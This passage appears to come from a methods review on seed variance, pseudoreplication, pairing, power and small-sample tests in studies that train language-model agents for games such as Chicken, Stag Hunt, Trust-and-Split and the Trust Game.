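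For the Stag Hunt, they report the share of runs that ended in each outcome. Two stag hunters earn 4 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. Both outcomes are stable, for the reason given earlier about players who learn together. Nine of the ten baseline runs ended with both players hunting hare. The average payoff was 1.30 ± 0.52, but no run can have scored close to 1.30, and the lower end of the interval, 0.78, is below what either outcome pays.

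In Matching Pennies, by contrast, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they don't, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. The two baseline players averaged −0.03 and 0.03, with an interval of ±0.09 over five seeds. An interval this narrow rules out a set of runs in which some players always won and others always lost. But the players had settled on fixed moves at the learning rate used in the other games, and Garcia Segura and colleagues lowered the rate to get the expected mixed play. Whether copies mix their moves or split into fixed ones can therefore depend on the learning rate as well as the game.

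The outcome can also depend on the prompt. In another Chicken experiment, one of two ordinary learners saw a record of all earlier moves in the episode. This informed player reached its preferred equilibrium in four of five runs when the letters S and G stood for the other player's moves, but ended up in its worse equilibrium every time when the letters were N and M. When training began, 40 percent of rounds favoured the informed player with S and G, while 46 percent favoured its opponent with N and M. Even without the second result, four wins in five would have been weak evidence that the extra information helped, since a fair coin does at least that well 19 percent of the time.

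The main experiments replace one ordinary learner with a shaper, an agent trained to influence how its opponent learns. Their method, ShapeLLM, works as follows:

1. The two agents play a trial of five episodes, each with 20 rounds.
2. The opponent updates its weights after every episode, to earn more in the next one.
3. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of every combination of moves in the trial so far. The count carries over between episodes, so it reflects changes in the opponent's behaviour.
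4. The shaper updates its own weights only after the whole trial. Its reward therefore includes the effect of its early moves on what the opponent later learned to do.

With a shaper present, the split outcomes disappeared. In Chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 ± 0.01 over five seeds and its opponent earned 1.01. In the Stag Hunt, both players earned 3.96 ± 0.02, so every run must have ended with both hunting stag. The shaper also exploited its opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a maximum payoff of 4, where it earned 3.96 and the opponent earned 0.10, less than it would have earned from mutual defection.

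Part of this agreement between seeds comes from tuning. Garcia Segura and colleagues saw large differences between seeds under the default settings, so they reduced the shaper's learning rate and the size of its updates, with different values for different games and opponents. The five seeds show that the tuned settings are reliable, but a researcher who applies ShapeLLM to a new game may see large differences again. When Garcia Segura and colleagues reversed the order of the moves in the Chicken prompt, one run in five got stuck with both players swerving, even after they had added an incentive to explore.

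### Ordinary training and the drift to greed

Piche and colleagues designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which cooperation depends on honest communication. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each, then simultaneously claim a number of coins. If their claims total more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. The hands and claims become public before the next round, so a lie can have consequences in later rounds.

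The best joint strategy is for both players to tell the truth and let the winning hand take all ten coins. One player then gets 100 points and the other gets none, an average of 50, and each player should win about equally often over many rounds. If both always claim ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. But within a single round, claiming more never reduces a player's own share, so ordinary reinforcement learning trains agents to claim more.

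For ordinary training, they use a form of GRPO for repeated games. The software plays a group of *K* complete games with the same simulation seed, so the hands are the same in each. The agent's advantage at a given point is its total payoff from then on minus the average for the other *K* − 1 games. Training raises the probability of moves with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

Eight copies of Qwen-2.5-7B trained this way averaged 27.5 points, with a standard deviation of zero, in Trust-and-Split when each played a copy with the same training seed. They told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins. Piche and colleagues saw the same drift in Llama and Gemma models, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game where players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. They do not say how many seeds their curves represent. The agreement across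 models and games makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show how often training Llama, for example, would produce a cooperative agent.

### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that cooperate without becoming easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm called Advantage Alignment. It changes the number by which training judges each move. Write *A*¹ₜ for the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *A*²ₜ for its opponent's. Ordinary training uses *A*¹ₜ alone. Advantage Alignment uses

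*A*¹ₜ + βγ *A*²ₜ (γ*A*¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*¹ₜ₋₂ + …).

The bracket measures how well the agent has done so far, with more weight on recent rounds. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, the bracket is positive and training favours moves that also help the opponent. If it has been doing badly, the bracket is negative and training favours moves that hurt the opponent.

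For example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a generous move might have an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its opponent. Ordinary training discourages this move whatever happened in earlier rounds. If the only earlier round had an advantage of +1 for the agent, Advantage Alignment scores the move at −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.31 and encourages it. If that round had an advantage of −1 instead, the score is −1.31 and training discourages the move more strongly than usual. Over many games, this teaches the agent to return good treatment and punish bad.

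The calculation requires both players' payoffs during training, but the finished agent doesn't need them to play. In half of the training games, the agent plays against a stored earlier version of itself, which prevents it from learning a strategy that only works against its latest version.

Eight copies trained with this method averaged 41.6 points in Trust-and-Split, with a standard deviation of 8.5. Piche and colleagues' training curves show that two copies finished at the greedy level and six did better. If the two greedy copies scored 27.5 and the other six all scored the same, those six would need 46.3 each to give this average, and the standard deviation would be 8.7. Nearly all of the reported spread therefore comes from the gap between the two groups, and a typical successful copy scores higher than the average.

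Two of eight copies also stayed at the greedy level in the game with hats, books and balls. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only one copy was unstable, and the average score was still 2.96, where mutual cooperation earns 3.

The copies seem to have failed for a technical reason, not because they learned that greed was profitable. The probabilities computed when they generated text drifted away from those computed during training, which led to bad updates and then to badly formed replies. These replies had to be generated again, so the failing copies also completed fewer training steps in the same time. A technical fix might therefore prevent the failures without any change to the reward.

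The measured spread also depends on the partner. Against greedy players, the eight copies averaged 26.2 with a standard deviation of only 1.4. A failed copy would earn about 27.5 in this test, roughly the same as a successful copy that refuses to be exploited. The copies resisted exploitation, but their scores cannot be used to tell which of them would cooperate with a better partner.

Three copies trained without the stored earlier versions averaged 42.1 in Trust-and-Split with a standard deviation of 0.45. This looks much steadier than the full method, but it may be luck, because if each copy has a one-in-four chance of failing, all three will succeed 42 percent of the time. For each game, Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably avoided greed. If they judged this on some of the same seeds, six successes in eight may overstate how well a new set of copies would do.

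Advantage Alignment did not transfer to Olmo 3 7B with the settings used for Qwen. All three copies broke down after about 400 training steps and produced malformed text. These failures are enough to show that the settings need retuning for Olmo, but not that the method cannot work with it.

### Supervised examples of play

Supervised training avoids the instability of two agents learning at once, because the correct answers are fixed in advance. Lu and colleagues calculated these answers from economic theory and wrote 400 examples for each of two kinds of player, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The self-interested player maximises its own expected payoff. The Kantian player gives equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. Each example contains the payoffs, the calculation and the resulting moves.

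They then tested the models on games that were not in the examples, including a simplified Trust Game with two choices for each player. The trustor invests or doesn't, and the trustee shares the gain or keeps it. In one version, each player gets 30 points if the trustor doesn't invest and 50 if the trustor invests and the trustee shares. If the trustee keeps the gain, the trustee gets 80 and the trustor gets 20.

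| Model | Invests as trustor | Shares as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 95% |
| Trained to be self-interested | 100% | 55% |
| Trained to be Kantian | 99% | 88% |

Both trained models invested almost every time, as the original model did, so training had a visible effect only on behaviour as the trustee. A self-interested trustee should never share, and in the game used for training, this model never cooperated after seeing the other player's move. In the Trust Game, it shared 33 percent of the time when keeping the gain paid 80 points, and 77 percent when keeping it paid 90 and left the trustor with only 10. Self-interest cannot explain why it shared more when keeping paid better. The model seems to have learned how to play the training game without acquiring a general preference for its own payoff.

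These percentages come from 50 sessions per model, with six versions of the Trust Game in each. A session is a set of separate conversations with a finished model, and Lu and colleagues describe neither a training seed nor a repeated fine-tuning run. With 300 replies per model, sampling alone gives each percentage a standard error of at most 3 points, so the 33-point gap between these two trained trustees is too large to be sampling noise. Another fine-tuning run of the self-interested model might still produce a trustee that shares 20 percent of the time, or 90 percent. The 55 percent figure describes a mixture of replies from one model, and a reader cannot tell whether other copies would each give a similar mixture or whether some would mostly give one reply and others the opposite.

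The standard errors on their estimates of the models' preferences also leave out any variation that a second fine-tuning run would introduce. For the Kantian model, they estimate a moral weight of 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but they obtained its standard error of 0.04 only by resampling the sessions.

Hsing and colleagues trained a model to persuade others as well as to cooperate. Their Red-Black Game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team argue in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. A larger model, Kimi-K2, produced the training text by playing 10,000 games. Hsing and colleagues kept only the examples that chose cooperation and justified it by appealing to the common good.

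One trained agent among four unmodified ones raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 percent in scenarios absent from the training text. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not give reasons, the rate was 38 percent, so most of the gain came from its arguments. A team of five trained agents cooperated in 95.6 percent of rounds, but these were apparently five instances of the same trained copy. The results are averages over ten games per scenario and team composition, or five in some later experiments, and the description of the training does not mention a training seed.

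Results from other trained models make a fluke somewhat less likely. The same recipe applied to Llama-3.1-8B raised cooperation among unmodified Llama agents from 62.7 to 97.0 percent. Training on arguments for defection had the opposite effect, and one such agent reduced cooperation from 62 to 13 percent. A Qwen copy trained on general reasoning problems had little effect. The content of the training text therefore probably determines the direction of the change. But each of these runs changed the base model or the data, so they don't show how much the 62.2 percent would vary with the training seed.

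The repeated games do show some splitting of another kind, between whole games. With two trained agents among three Mistral agents, the cooperation rate in the abstract version of the game was 76 ± 27 percent over five games. If each round independently had a 76 percent chance of cooperation, the standard deviation between ten-round games would be about 14 points. Assuming the printed 27 is a standard deviation, the actual spread was about twice that, so rounds within a game tended to have similar outcomes. Early votes probably influenced later rounds through the prompts, as in the Donor Game.

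## Planning the runs: what to repeat and how often

The number of runs a study needs depends on its claim. A researcher can test a claim about one finished model, such as "This model sends strangers about $3", by playing more games with that model. Testing a claim about a training method, such as "Training on these documents makes a model less trusting", requires repeating the training.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) separates the two cases in the same way. Someone who buys access to a finished model cannot vary its training, so they can study only the variation in the test. That variation can still mislead. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when 500 were used.

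Researchers who want to claim that a result holds for other training documents or base models need to vary those as well as the training seed. Kumar and colleagues trained all three copies in a condition on the same documents, so we cannot tell from their seeds whether a newly written set would have the same effect. They repeated their experiments on a second base model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and one result changed. In one version of the Trust Game, a random device decided the returns, and the model saw an exploitative record of its earlier returns. With Qwen, the copies trained on exploitative users (the antisocial copies) sent more than those trained on helpful users (the prosocial copies), $7.2 against $5.4. With OLMo, the prosocial copies sent more, $6.5 against $3.5.

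The same limit applies to any study that starts from a few base models. *One Model, Two Paths* (2026) reports six training runs per method, using three data orders for each of two starting models. It describes these as repetitions within two models, not as independent pretraining runs.

### Trained copies, games and the standard error

Suppose a researcher trains *S* copies in one condition and each copy plays *n* games. The variance of the condition's mean is

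σ²_seed/*S* + σ²_within/(*S*·*n*).

Here σ²_seed, the seed variance, is the variance of the copies' true averages, where a copy's true average is the mean amount it would send over endless games. The within-copy variance, σ²_within, is the variance of single games played by one copy. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. The formula assumes that the copies are independent and that each copy's games are independent draws from its own behaviour.

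In an invented Trust Game study, σ_seed is $1.50 and σ_within is $3. With three copies playing 100 games each, the variance of the mean is 2.25/3 + 9/300 = 0.78, so the standard error is about $0.88.

| Trained copies | Games per copy | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | $0.88 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | $0.87 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | $0.64 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | $0.62 |

Playing ten times as many games with the same three copies improves the estimate by about a cent, because it shrinks only the second term, which was already small. The first term stays at 0.75. Spreading the original 300 games over six copies improves the estimate far more.

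Treating the 300 games as independent gives a standard error of $0.19, which is their overall standard deviation, about $3.35, divided by the square root of 300. This mistake, called pseudoreplication, makes the result look more than four times as precise as it is. For estimating the effect of the training method, the 300 games give only about as much information as 14 games, each from a separately trained copy. If the same mistake were made when comparing two conditions that don't differ, a test meant to give false positives 5 percent of the time would give them about two-thirds of the time.

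The mistake is common enough in psychological research on language models that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists it among the threats to validity, with the example of 1,000 completions from one model analysed as 1,000 participants. It is also hard to notice because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, it shrinks the standard error without changing the estimate. That paper counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. This method avoids treating answers to one prompt as independent, but a claim about training also requires counting all the games played by one trained copy as one unit.

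Mixing different kinds of repetition in one error bar can cause the same problem. Kumar and colleagues tested their models' internal beliefs and calculated standard errors across three training seeds and five framings of each claim. If they treated the 15 combinations as independent, those error bars understate how much a copy trained with a new seed could differ. They also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Those results are easier to judge, because the error bars cover only the three seeds and the plot shows each copy as a separate dot.

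The formula also gives the most efficient number of games per copy, *n*. If training one copy costs as much as *C* games, *n* is (σ_within/σ_seed)√*C*. In the invented study σ_within is twice σ_seed, so at *C* = 10,000 each copy should play about 200 games. A long multi-agent simulation might cost a hundredth of a training run, in which case 20 per copy would be enough. Once each copy has played that many, extra money is better spent on training another copy.

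### What to vary between copies

Copies trained with different seeds still share whatever the researcher holds fixed, such as the documents and the learning rate. If those fixed choices happen to suit one condition, every copy benefits. Bouthillier and colleagues express this as a correlation. If *k* runs each have variance *V* and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

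*V*/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*)ρ*V*.

More runs shrink the first term, but the second grows towards ρ*V*. With ρ = 0.3, ten runs give as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of runs can give more than 3.3 independent ones would.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness affects results on five machine-learning tasks, two of them fine-tuning BERT. They varied one source at a time, training 200 times for each. Changing the sample of data caused the most variation, and changing the model's starting values generally caused less than half as much variance. When they varied only the starting values, 100 runs gave at most about as much information as two fully independent repetitions, each with its own search for good training settings. When they varied everything except that search, 100 runs gave as much information as 2 to 100 such repetitions, depending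 on the task. This second method took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 when the search was repeated each time.

These models were mostly small and were tested on accuracy, so the proportions may differ for trust or cooperation. The advice is still easy to follow. A researcher with 12,000 documents can have the training seed determine which 10,000 each copy is trained on, as well as the data order and the adapter's starting values. The spread between copies will probably grow, because it will include variation from the choice of documents, which is left out when every copy is trained on the same sample.

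### Pairing conditions by seed

A study that compares two conditions can use the same training seeds in both, then compare the two copies that share each seed. For one such pair, the variance of the difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = σ²_A + σ²_B − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the copies' averages in the two conditions and ρ is the correlation between paired copies. For the mean difference over *S* pairs, this is divided by *S*.

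Suppose both standard deviations are $1.50 and there are three pairs. If ρ is zero, the standard error of the difference is $1.22. It falls to $0.55 if ρ is 0.8 and rises to $1.50 if ρ is −0.5. (Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing but give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. The variances add, not the standard deviations, so the correct figure for one pair here is $2.12 instead of $3.)

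Reusing a seed across two conditions helps only if it produces the same random choices in both and those choices push behaviour the same way. With the same seed, two LoRA adapters of the same rank on the same base model can start from identical matrices. If the two sets of documents match one to one, as Kumar and colleagues' do, the same shuffle can also put documents about the same task at the same training step.

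The same seed number gives unrelated data orders when two conditions use datasets of different lengths, and different starting matrices when they use adapters of different ranks. If one condition draws an extra random number early on, every later draw can change. Reinforcement learning runs are even harder to pair, because as soon as the players in two runs choose different moves, they train on different games.

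Researchers can match the runs they compare more exactly. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend seeding each source of randomness separately, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. In *One Model, Two Paths*, the methods being compared restart from the same weights, optimiser state, random state and position in the data.

Even an exact match does not guarantee that paired results will be positively correlated. In Yang and Park's small models, which starting values worked well depended on the data order, so it may also depend on the condition. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' Chicken experiment, changing the letters that stood for the moves reversed which player did better. If such a change were the intervention, pairing could make the comparison noisier.

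The best evidence for pairing seeds comes from a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households all learn by reinforcement learning. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained it with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both, under three goals for the government. Across those goals, the correlation between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality and from 0.92 to 0.99 for economic output.

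When the government's goal combined output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. Analysing the runs in pairs gave a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they were independent, the interval widened to −0.097 to 0.018, which is compatible with no effect. If the correlation between paired runs is 0.9, pairing gives the same precision as ten times as many independent runs.

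Sharma's explanation is that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, the seed largely determines which, and basic income changes the outcome only slightly within that regime. Consistent with this, policies learned with the same seed were much closer to each other than policies learned with different seeds, at least in economic output. A fine-tuned trustor could behave similarly if the seed determined whether training produced a cautious or a generous player and the documents then shifted that player's behaviour slightly. This study isn't enough to assume so, however, because it used only one simulator and no language models.

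Pairing a few copies leaves less information for estimating the noise, and the intervals have to be wider to allow for that. Sharma's claim that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation ρ is zero is therefore true of the variance but not of the interval width. With three pairs, pairing typically narrows the interval only if ρ is above about 0.6. Three pairs are also too few to estimate ρ, so the decision to analyse them as pairs has to be based on the design or on earlier runs.

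Three paired runs can be informative when the difference between the methods is similar in each pair. *DISCOVER* (2026) compares a method of choosing training data with random choice. With 10 percent of the data, the method won in all three paired runs, by an average of 3.25 points (standard deviation 0.45, 95 percent interval 2.12 to 4.37). With 5 percent of the data, the results varied more, and the method did worse than random choice in the first run, but the gap was within the noise between seeds.

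### Power and the trouble with small pilots

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80 percent power with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 percent level, each condition needs roughly

16(σ/δ)²

trained copies, where σ is the standard deviation of the copies' averages and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. In the invented study, with 100 games per copy, σ is $1.53. Detecting a difference of $2 takes about 10 copies per condition, while detecting $1 takes about 38. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of copies.

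Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, work through a case from reinforcement learning with simulated robots. They trained two versions of an algorithm with five seeds each. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not statistically significant, but they calculated that a test with five seeds per version would miss a real difference of this size 51 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for ten seeds. When they trained ten of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

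Their calculation assumes a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would need about 13 seeds. It also takes δ from the pilot, which is risky because promising pilots often overestimate the effect. It is safer to set δ to the smallest difference that would matter in the application, which for a study of trust might be $1 out of $10.

Small samples can also produce spurious differences. In another example, Colas and colleagues found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two groups of five runs of the same algorithm. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and got a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so some splits will look extreme, and Henderson and colleagues do not say how they chose theirs. Still, the example shows how different two groups of five runs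 can look without any intervention.

The weakest part of a power calculation is usually σ. If the copies' averages follow a normal distribution, a pilot gives these 95 percent intervals for the true standard deviation, as multiples of the observed one:

| Copies in the pilot | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The number of seeds needed depends on σ squared, so an error in estimating σ becomes a larger error in the planned number of seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that they would need about 11 seeds per condition to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2. Both figures are consistent with a calculation for 90 percent power using 4.4 points, the standard deviation of the three overall scores given earlier. But a standard deviation estimated from three scores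 is so uncertain that the number needed for the larger effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. Their conclusion that seed variance exceeded the effect of every intervention they tested is based on the same three scores.

Small pilots also tend to underestimate σ. Colas and colleagues show that a plausible underestimate from 5 runs can lead a researcher to plan 7 runs per condition when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main study than the calculation gives. Few researchers who fine-tune large models can run a pilot of that size, since it alone would be larger than most published studies.

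Pooling the spread from several conditions takes less compute. Four conditions with three copies each give an interval of about 0.7 to 1.9 times the pooled standard deviation, which is much narrower than the interval from one condition alone. Pooling works only if the spread is about equal across conditions, which may not hold for giving in Kumar and colleagues' Dictator Game. Another option is to calculate the number of copies for several values of σ and report the whole range. In a game with a $10 endowment, this range has an upper limit because averages between $0 and $10 cannot have a true standard deviation above $5.

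Henderson and colleagues suggest using the completed runs to check whether a study has enough of them. The researcher raises one set of results by, say, 25 percent, draws many new samples from the original and raised results, and counts how often a test detects the increase. If the test rarely detects it, the study needs more runs. With only three copies, however, every new sample is drawn from the same three numbers, and one in nine contains the same copy three times.

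Bouthillier and colleagues instead base the target on how often a run of method A beats a run of method B, and recommend 75 percent as the smallest advantage worth claiming. Detecting that advantage with a 5 percent false-positive rate and a 5 percent false-negative rate takes 29 runs of each method. If results are normally distributed, winning 75 percent of the time corresponds to a difference in means of about one standard deviation, or roughly $1.50 in the invented study. This target suits someone who will train and deploy a single copy, because it describes how likely that copy is to beat one trained with the other method.

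### Adding copies after seeing results

Because σ is so uncertain at the start, it makes sense to train some copies, look at the results and then decide whether to train more. But stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant makes a false positive more likely. If there is no real difference and a researcher tests at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 percent.

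A stopping rule fixed before the first run can keep repeated testing from producing too many false alarms. For example, a researcher could commit to testing after five copies per condition and again after ten, each time at the 2.5 percent level, and to stopping at ten whatever the result. The total false-alarm rate then stays at or below 5 percent, provided the actual rate for each test is no higher than 2.5 percent.

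Another rule uses the first copies only to estimate σ. After five copies per condition, the researcher calculates the spread within each condition without looking at the difference between conditions, uses that spread to choose the final number of copies, and tests once at the end. This has little effect on the false-alarm rate, because the spread within conditions contains almost no information about which condition sends more.

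The rule should also cover failed runs. A machine crash is a good reason to restart a run, since it has nothing to do with how the model plays. Malformed replies, like those from Piche and colleagues' two failed copies, are a harder case. Whether to count such copies depends on whether the claim is about how the method performs overall or only when a run succeeds. The researcher should decide this before seeing the scores.

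Henderson and colleagues criticise selecting the best few runs from a larger set. Among five copies from one condition, the highest average is typically 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean, or $1.74 in the invented study. *DISCOVER* avoids such selection by fixing the seeds in advance and reporting every run launched.

### Whether three copies are enough

One reason to keep studies small is computing time. At the 22 to 30 hours per run in Kumar and colleagues' study, going from three to ten copies in just two conditions would add 308 to 420 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Much of that time would be wasted if the effect is large. In the invented study, three copies per condition would detect a $6 difference more than 90 percent of the time.

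Results from some training methods also vary little across seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on programming tasks with two model sizes. It compares three rules for choosing the tests that determine the reward, using three seeds for each combination of rule and model size. For the larger model, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points across seeds. The rules hardly changed accuracy (two of them scored 61.7 and 61.6 percent), but they changed how the programs failed, and that trade-off was consistent across seeds. Three runs were reasonable evidence for the trade-off, but they would be poor evidence that one rule gives better accuracy than another.

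At the other extreme, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) ran each condition only once because computing power was limited. The paper therefore presents its comparisons as descriptive and calls for at least five seeds for firm conclusions. It also reports tests that compare successive training steps, but warns that steps from one run are not independent. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing single runs missed about 75 percent of the improvements worth claiming and gave false alarms about 10 percent of the time.

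Researchers can often get a more precise comparison from the same number of runs by testing fewer conditions. Twelve runs divided among four conditions give three copies each, and in the invented study the standard error of a difference between two conditions is then $1.25. If the main question concerns only two of the conditions, the same twelve runs give six copies each and a standard error of $0.88. Researchers can run the other two conditions later, if the first two show an effect that needs explaining.

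A researcher cannot establish from three copies that the intervention works on nearly every copy, however large the average effect. If it fails on a share *f* of copies, all three will still succeed with probability (1 − *f*)³. That probability is 5 percent when *f* is 63 percent, so three successes in a row are compatible with a method that fails more often than it works. Ten successes out of ten lower this upper limit on the failure rate to 26 percent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one copy in ten fails, a researcher needs 29 successes and no failures.

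## Analysing and reporting three to ten runs

With only a few trained copies, the choice of analysis can determine whether a result looks convincing. In an invented Trust Game study, three antisocial copies, trained on documents about people who exploit others, send an average of $0.50, $1 and $6. Three prosocial copies send $5.50, $6 and $6.50. Each copy plays so many games that random variation in its answers barely affects its average. The analysis therefore treats each copy's average as one data point, which also avoids pseudoreplication.

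| | Antisocial | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $2.50 | $6.00 |
| Standard deviation | $3.04 | $0.50 |
| Standard error (SEM) | $1.76 | $0.29 |
| Mean ± 1 SEM | $0.74 to $4.26 | $5.71 to $6.29 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | −$5.06 to $10.06 | $4.76 to $7.24 |
| 95% prediction interval for the next copy | −$12.61 to $17.61 | $3.52 to $8.48 |

### What the error bars mean

The standard deviation measures how much the copies differ from one another. The antisocial copies lie $2 below, $1.50 below and $3.50 above their mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 18.5. Dividing by two, one less than the number of copies, and taking the square root gives $3.04. Some software divides by the number of copies instead, which gives $2.48. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a paper on modelling droplets, notes that the first figure is 1.22 times the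 second whenever there are three runs.

The SEM is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of copies. It estimates how far the mean of these three copies is likely to be from the mean of all copies the recipe could produce. In a chart with bars of ±1 SEM, the two conditions would be $1.45 apart, and many readers would take that gap as proof of an effect.

But with three copies, a bar of ±1 SEM is only a 58 percent confidence interval. The SEM is itself an estimate from three numbers, and when the copies happen to be close together it comes out far too small. The multiplier for a 95 percent interval has to allow for this, so it is 4.30 instead of the familiar 1.96. These figures assume that the copies' averages follow a normal distribution:

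| Copies | How often ±1 SEM contains the true mean | How often ±1.96 SEM does | Multiplier for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 81% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 66% | 92% | 2.26 |

If two SEM bars of equal length just touch, the p-value is about 0.23 with three copies per condition and 0.16 with very many copies. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training documents had no effect. A small gap between SEM bars is therefore weak evidence of an effect at any sample size.

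The confidence interval for the three antisocial copies includes every amount a trustor can send, so it puts no useful limit on the mean. It also includes impossible amounts, because the calculation ignores the limits of $0 and $10. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist with a warning against symmetric error bars that extend out of range. Plotting each copy as a dot avoids this problem and gives the reader more information.

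A confidence interval is about the mean of many copies. Someone who plans to train one more copy and deploy it needs a prediction interval instead:

mean ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*S*),

where *s* is the standard deviation, *S* is the number of copies and *t* is the multiplier from the table. With three copies, this interval is exactly twice as wide as the confidence interval. More copies shrink the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval only shrinks to about two standard deviations either side of the mean, because the next copy will still differ from the average one.

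### Testing the difference

Welch's test compares two means without assuming that the two conditions have the same spread. The means differ by $3.50, with a standard error of √(1.76² + 0.29²) = $1.78, so *t* is 1.97. Almost all of the noise comes from the three antisocial copies, so the test has only about 2.1 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information about the noise). This gives a p-value of 0.18, whereas the same *t* with hundreds of copies would give one just under 0.05. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −$3.80 to $10.80.

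An exact permutation test does not assume that the results are normally distributed. If the documents had no effect, any three of the six copies were equally likely to have the antisocial label. There are 20 ways to choose three copies from six, and the researcher calculates the difference in means for each. Six of the 20 give a difference of at least $3.50 in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 6/20 = 0.30.

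This test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however large the effect. Even if every antisocial copy sent less than every prosocial one, the actual labelling and its reverse would be 2 of the 20 possibilities. In studies that pair copies by training seed, the limit depends on the number of pairs, *S*. If there is no effect, each pair's difference could equally well have had the opposite sign, so there are 2^*S* equally likely patterns. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the smallest two-sided p-value as 2/2^*S*.

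| Copies per condition | Smallest p, permutation test | Smallest p, paired sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

The same limits apply to sign-flip tests, which use the sizes of the paired differences as well as their signs. *Multiple testing* (2026) works through a sign-flip test on six pairs from the Charles Darwin dataset that Ronald Fisher used to introduce the method. A pair with no difference drops out of an ordinary sign test and raises the limit, so six seeds with one tie cannot give a lower p-value than five without ties. Ties are plausible in the Trust Game because both copies may send nothing.

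A one-sided test halves these minimum p-values. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compares two ways of collecting training data for coding agents, with three trained models for each. On both benchmarks, all three models from one method beat all three from the other, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/20 = 0.05. The paper states that this is the smallest value its test could have produced. A two-sided test would have given 0.10, so the 0.05 is valid only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the scores. The second benchmark adds less evidence than a separate experiment would, because it was run on the same six models.

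*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) recommends claiming a small improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05. Three seeds can never meet the second condition. Du tried the rule with three paired seeds on image and text classifiers. In one text example, accuracy rose by 1.03 points and Welch's test gave p = 0.003, but the claim was rejected because the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24. Du describes this as deliberate caution, but a gain of 50 points would also have been rejected, so the result is no evidence that the 1.03-point gain was spurious. Du also expects five seeds to be enough for moderate effects, but the sign-flip test cannot give p below 0.063 with five pairs, so the rule needs at least six.

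The choice between a *t* test and an exact permutation test matters most when the copies agree. If the third antisocial copy's average were $1.50 instead of $6, Welch's p-value would drop to 0.0003, while the permutation test's could not go below 0.10. The *t* test gives more weight to the large gap between the groups, but it assumes a normal distribution, which nobody can check with three values. If one copy in four goes wrong, for example, three copies will often agree closely by luck. A careful report gives both p-values and the smallest p-value the permutation test could have produced.

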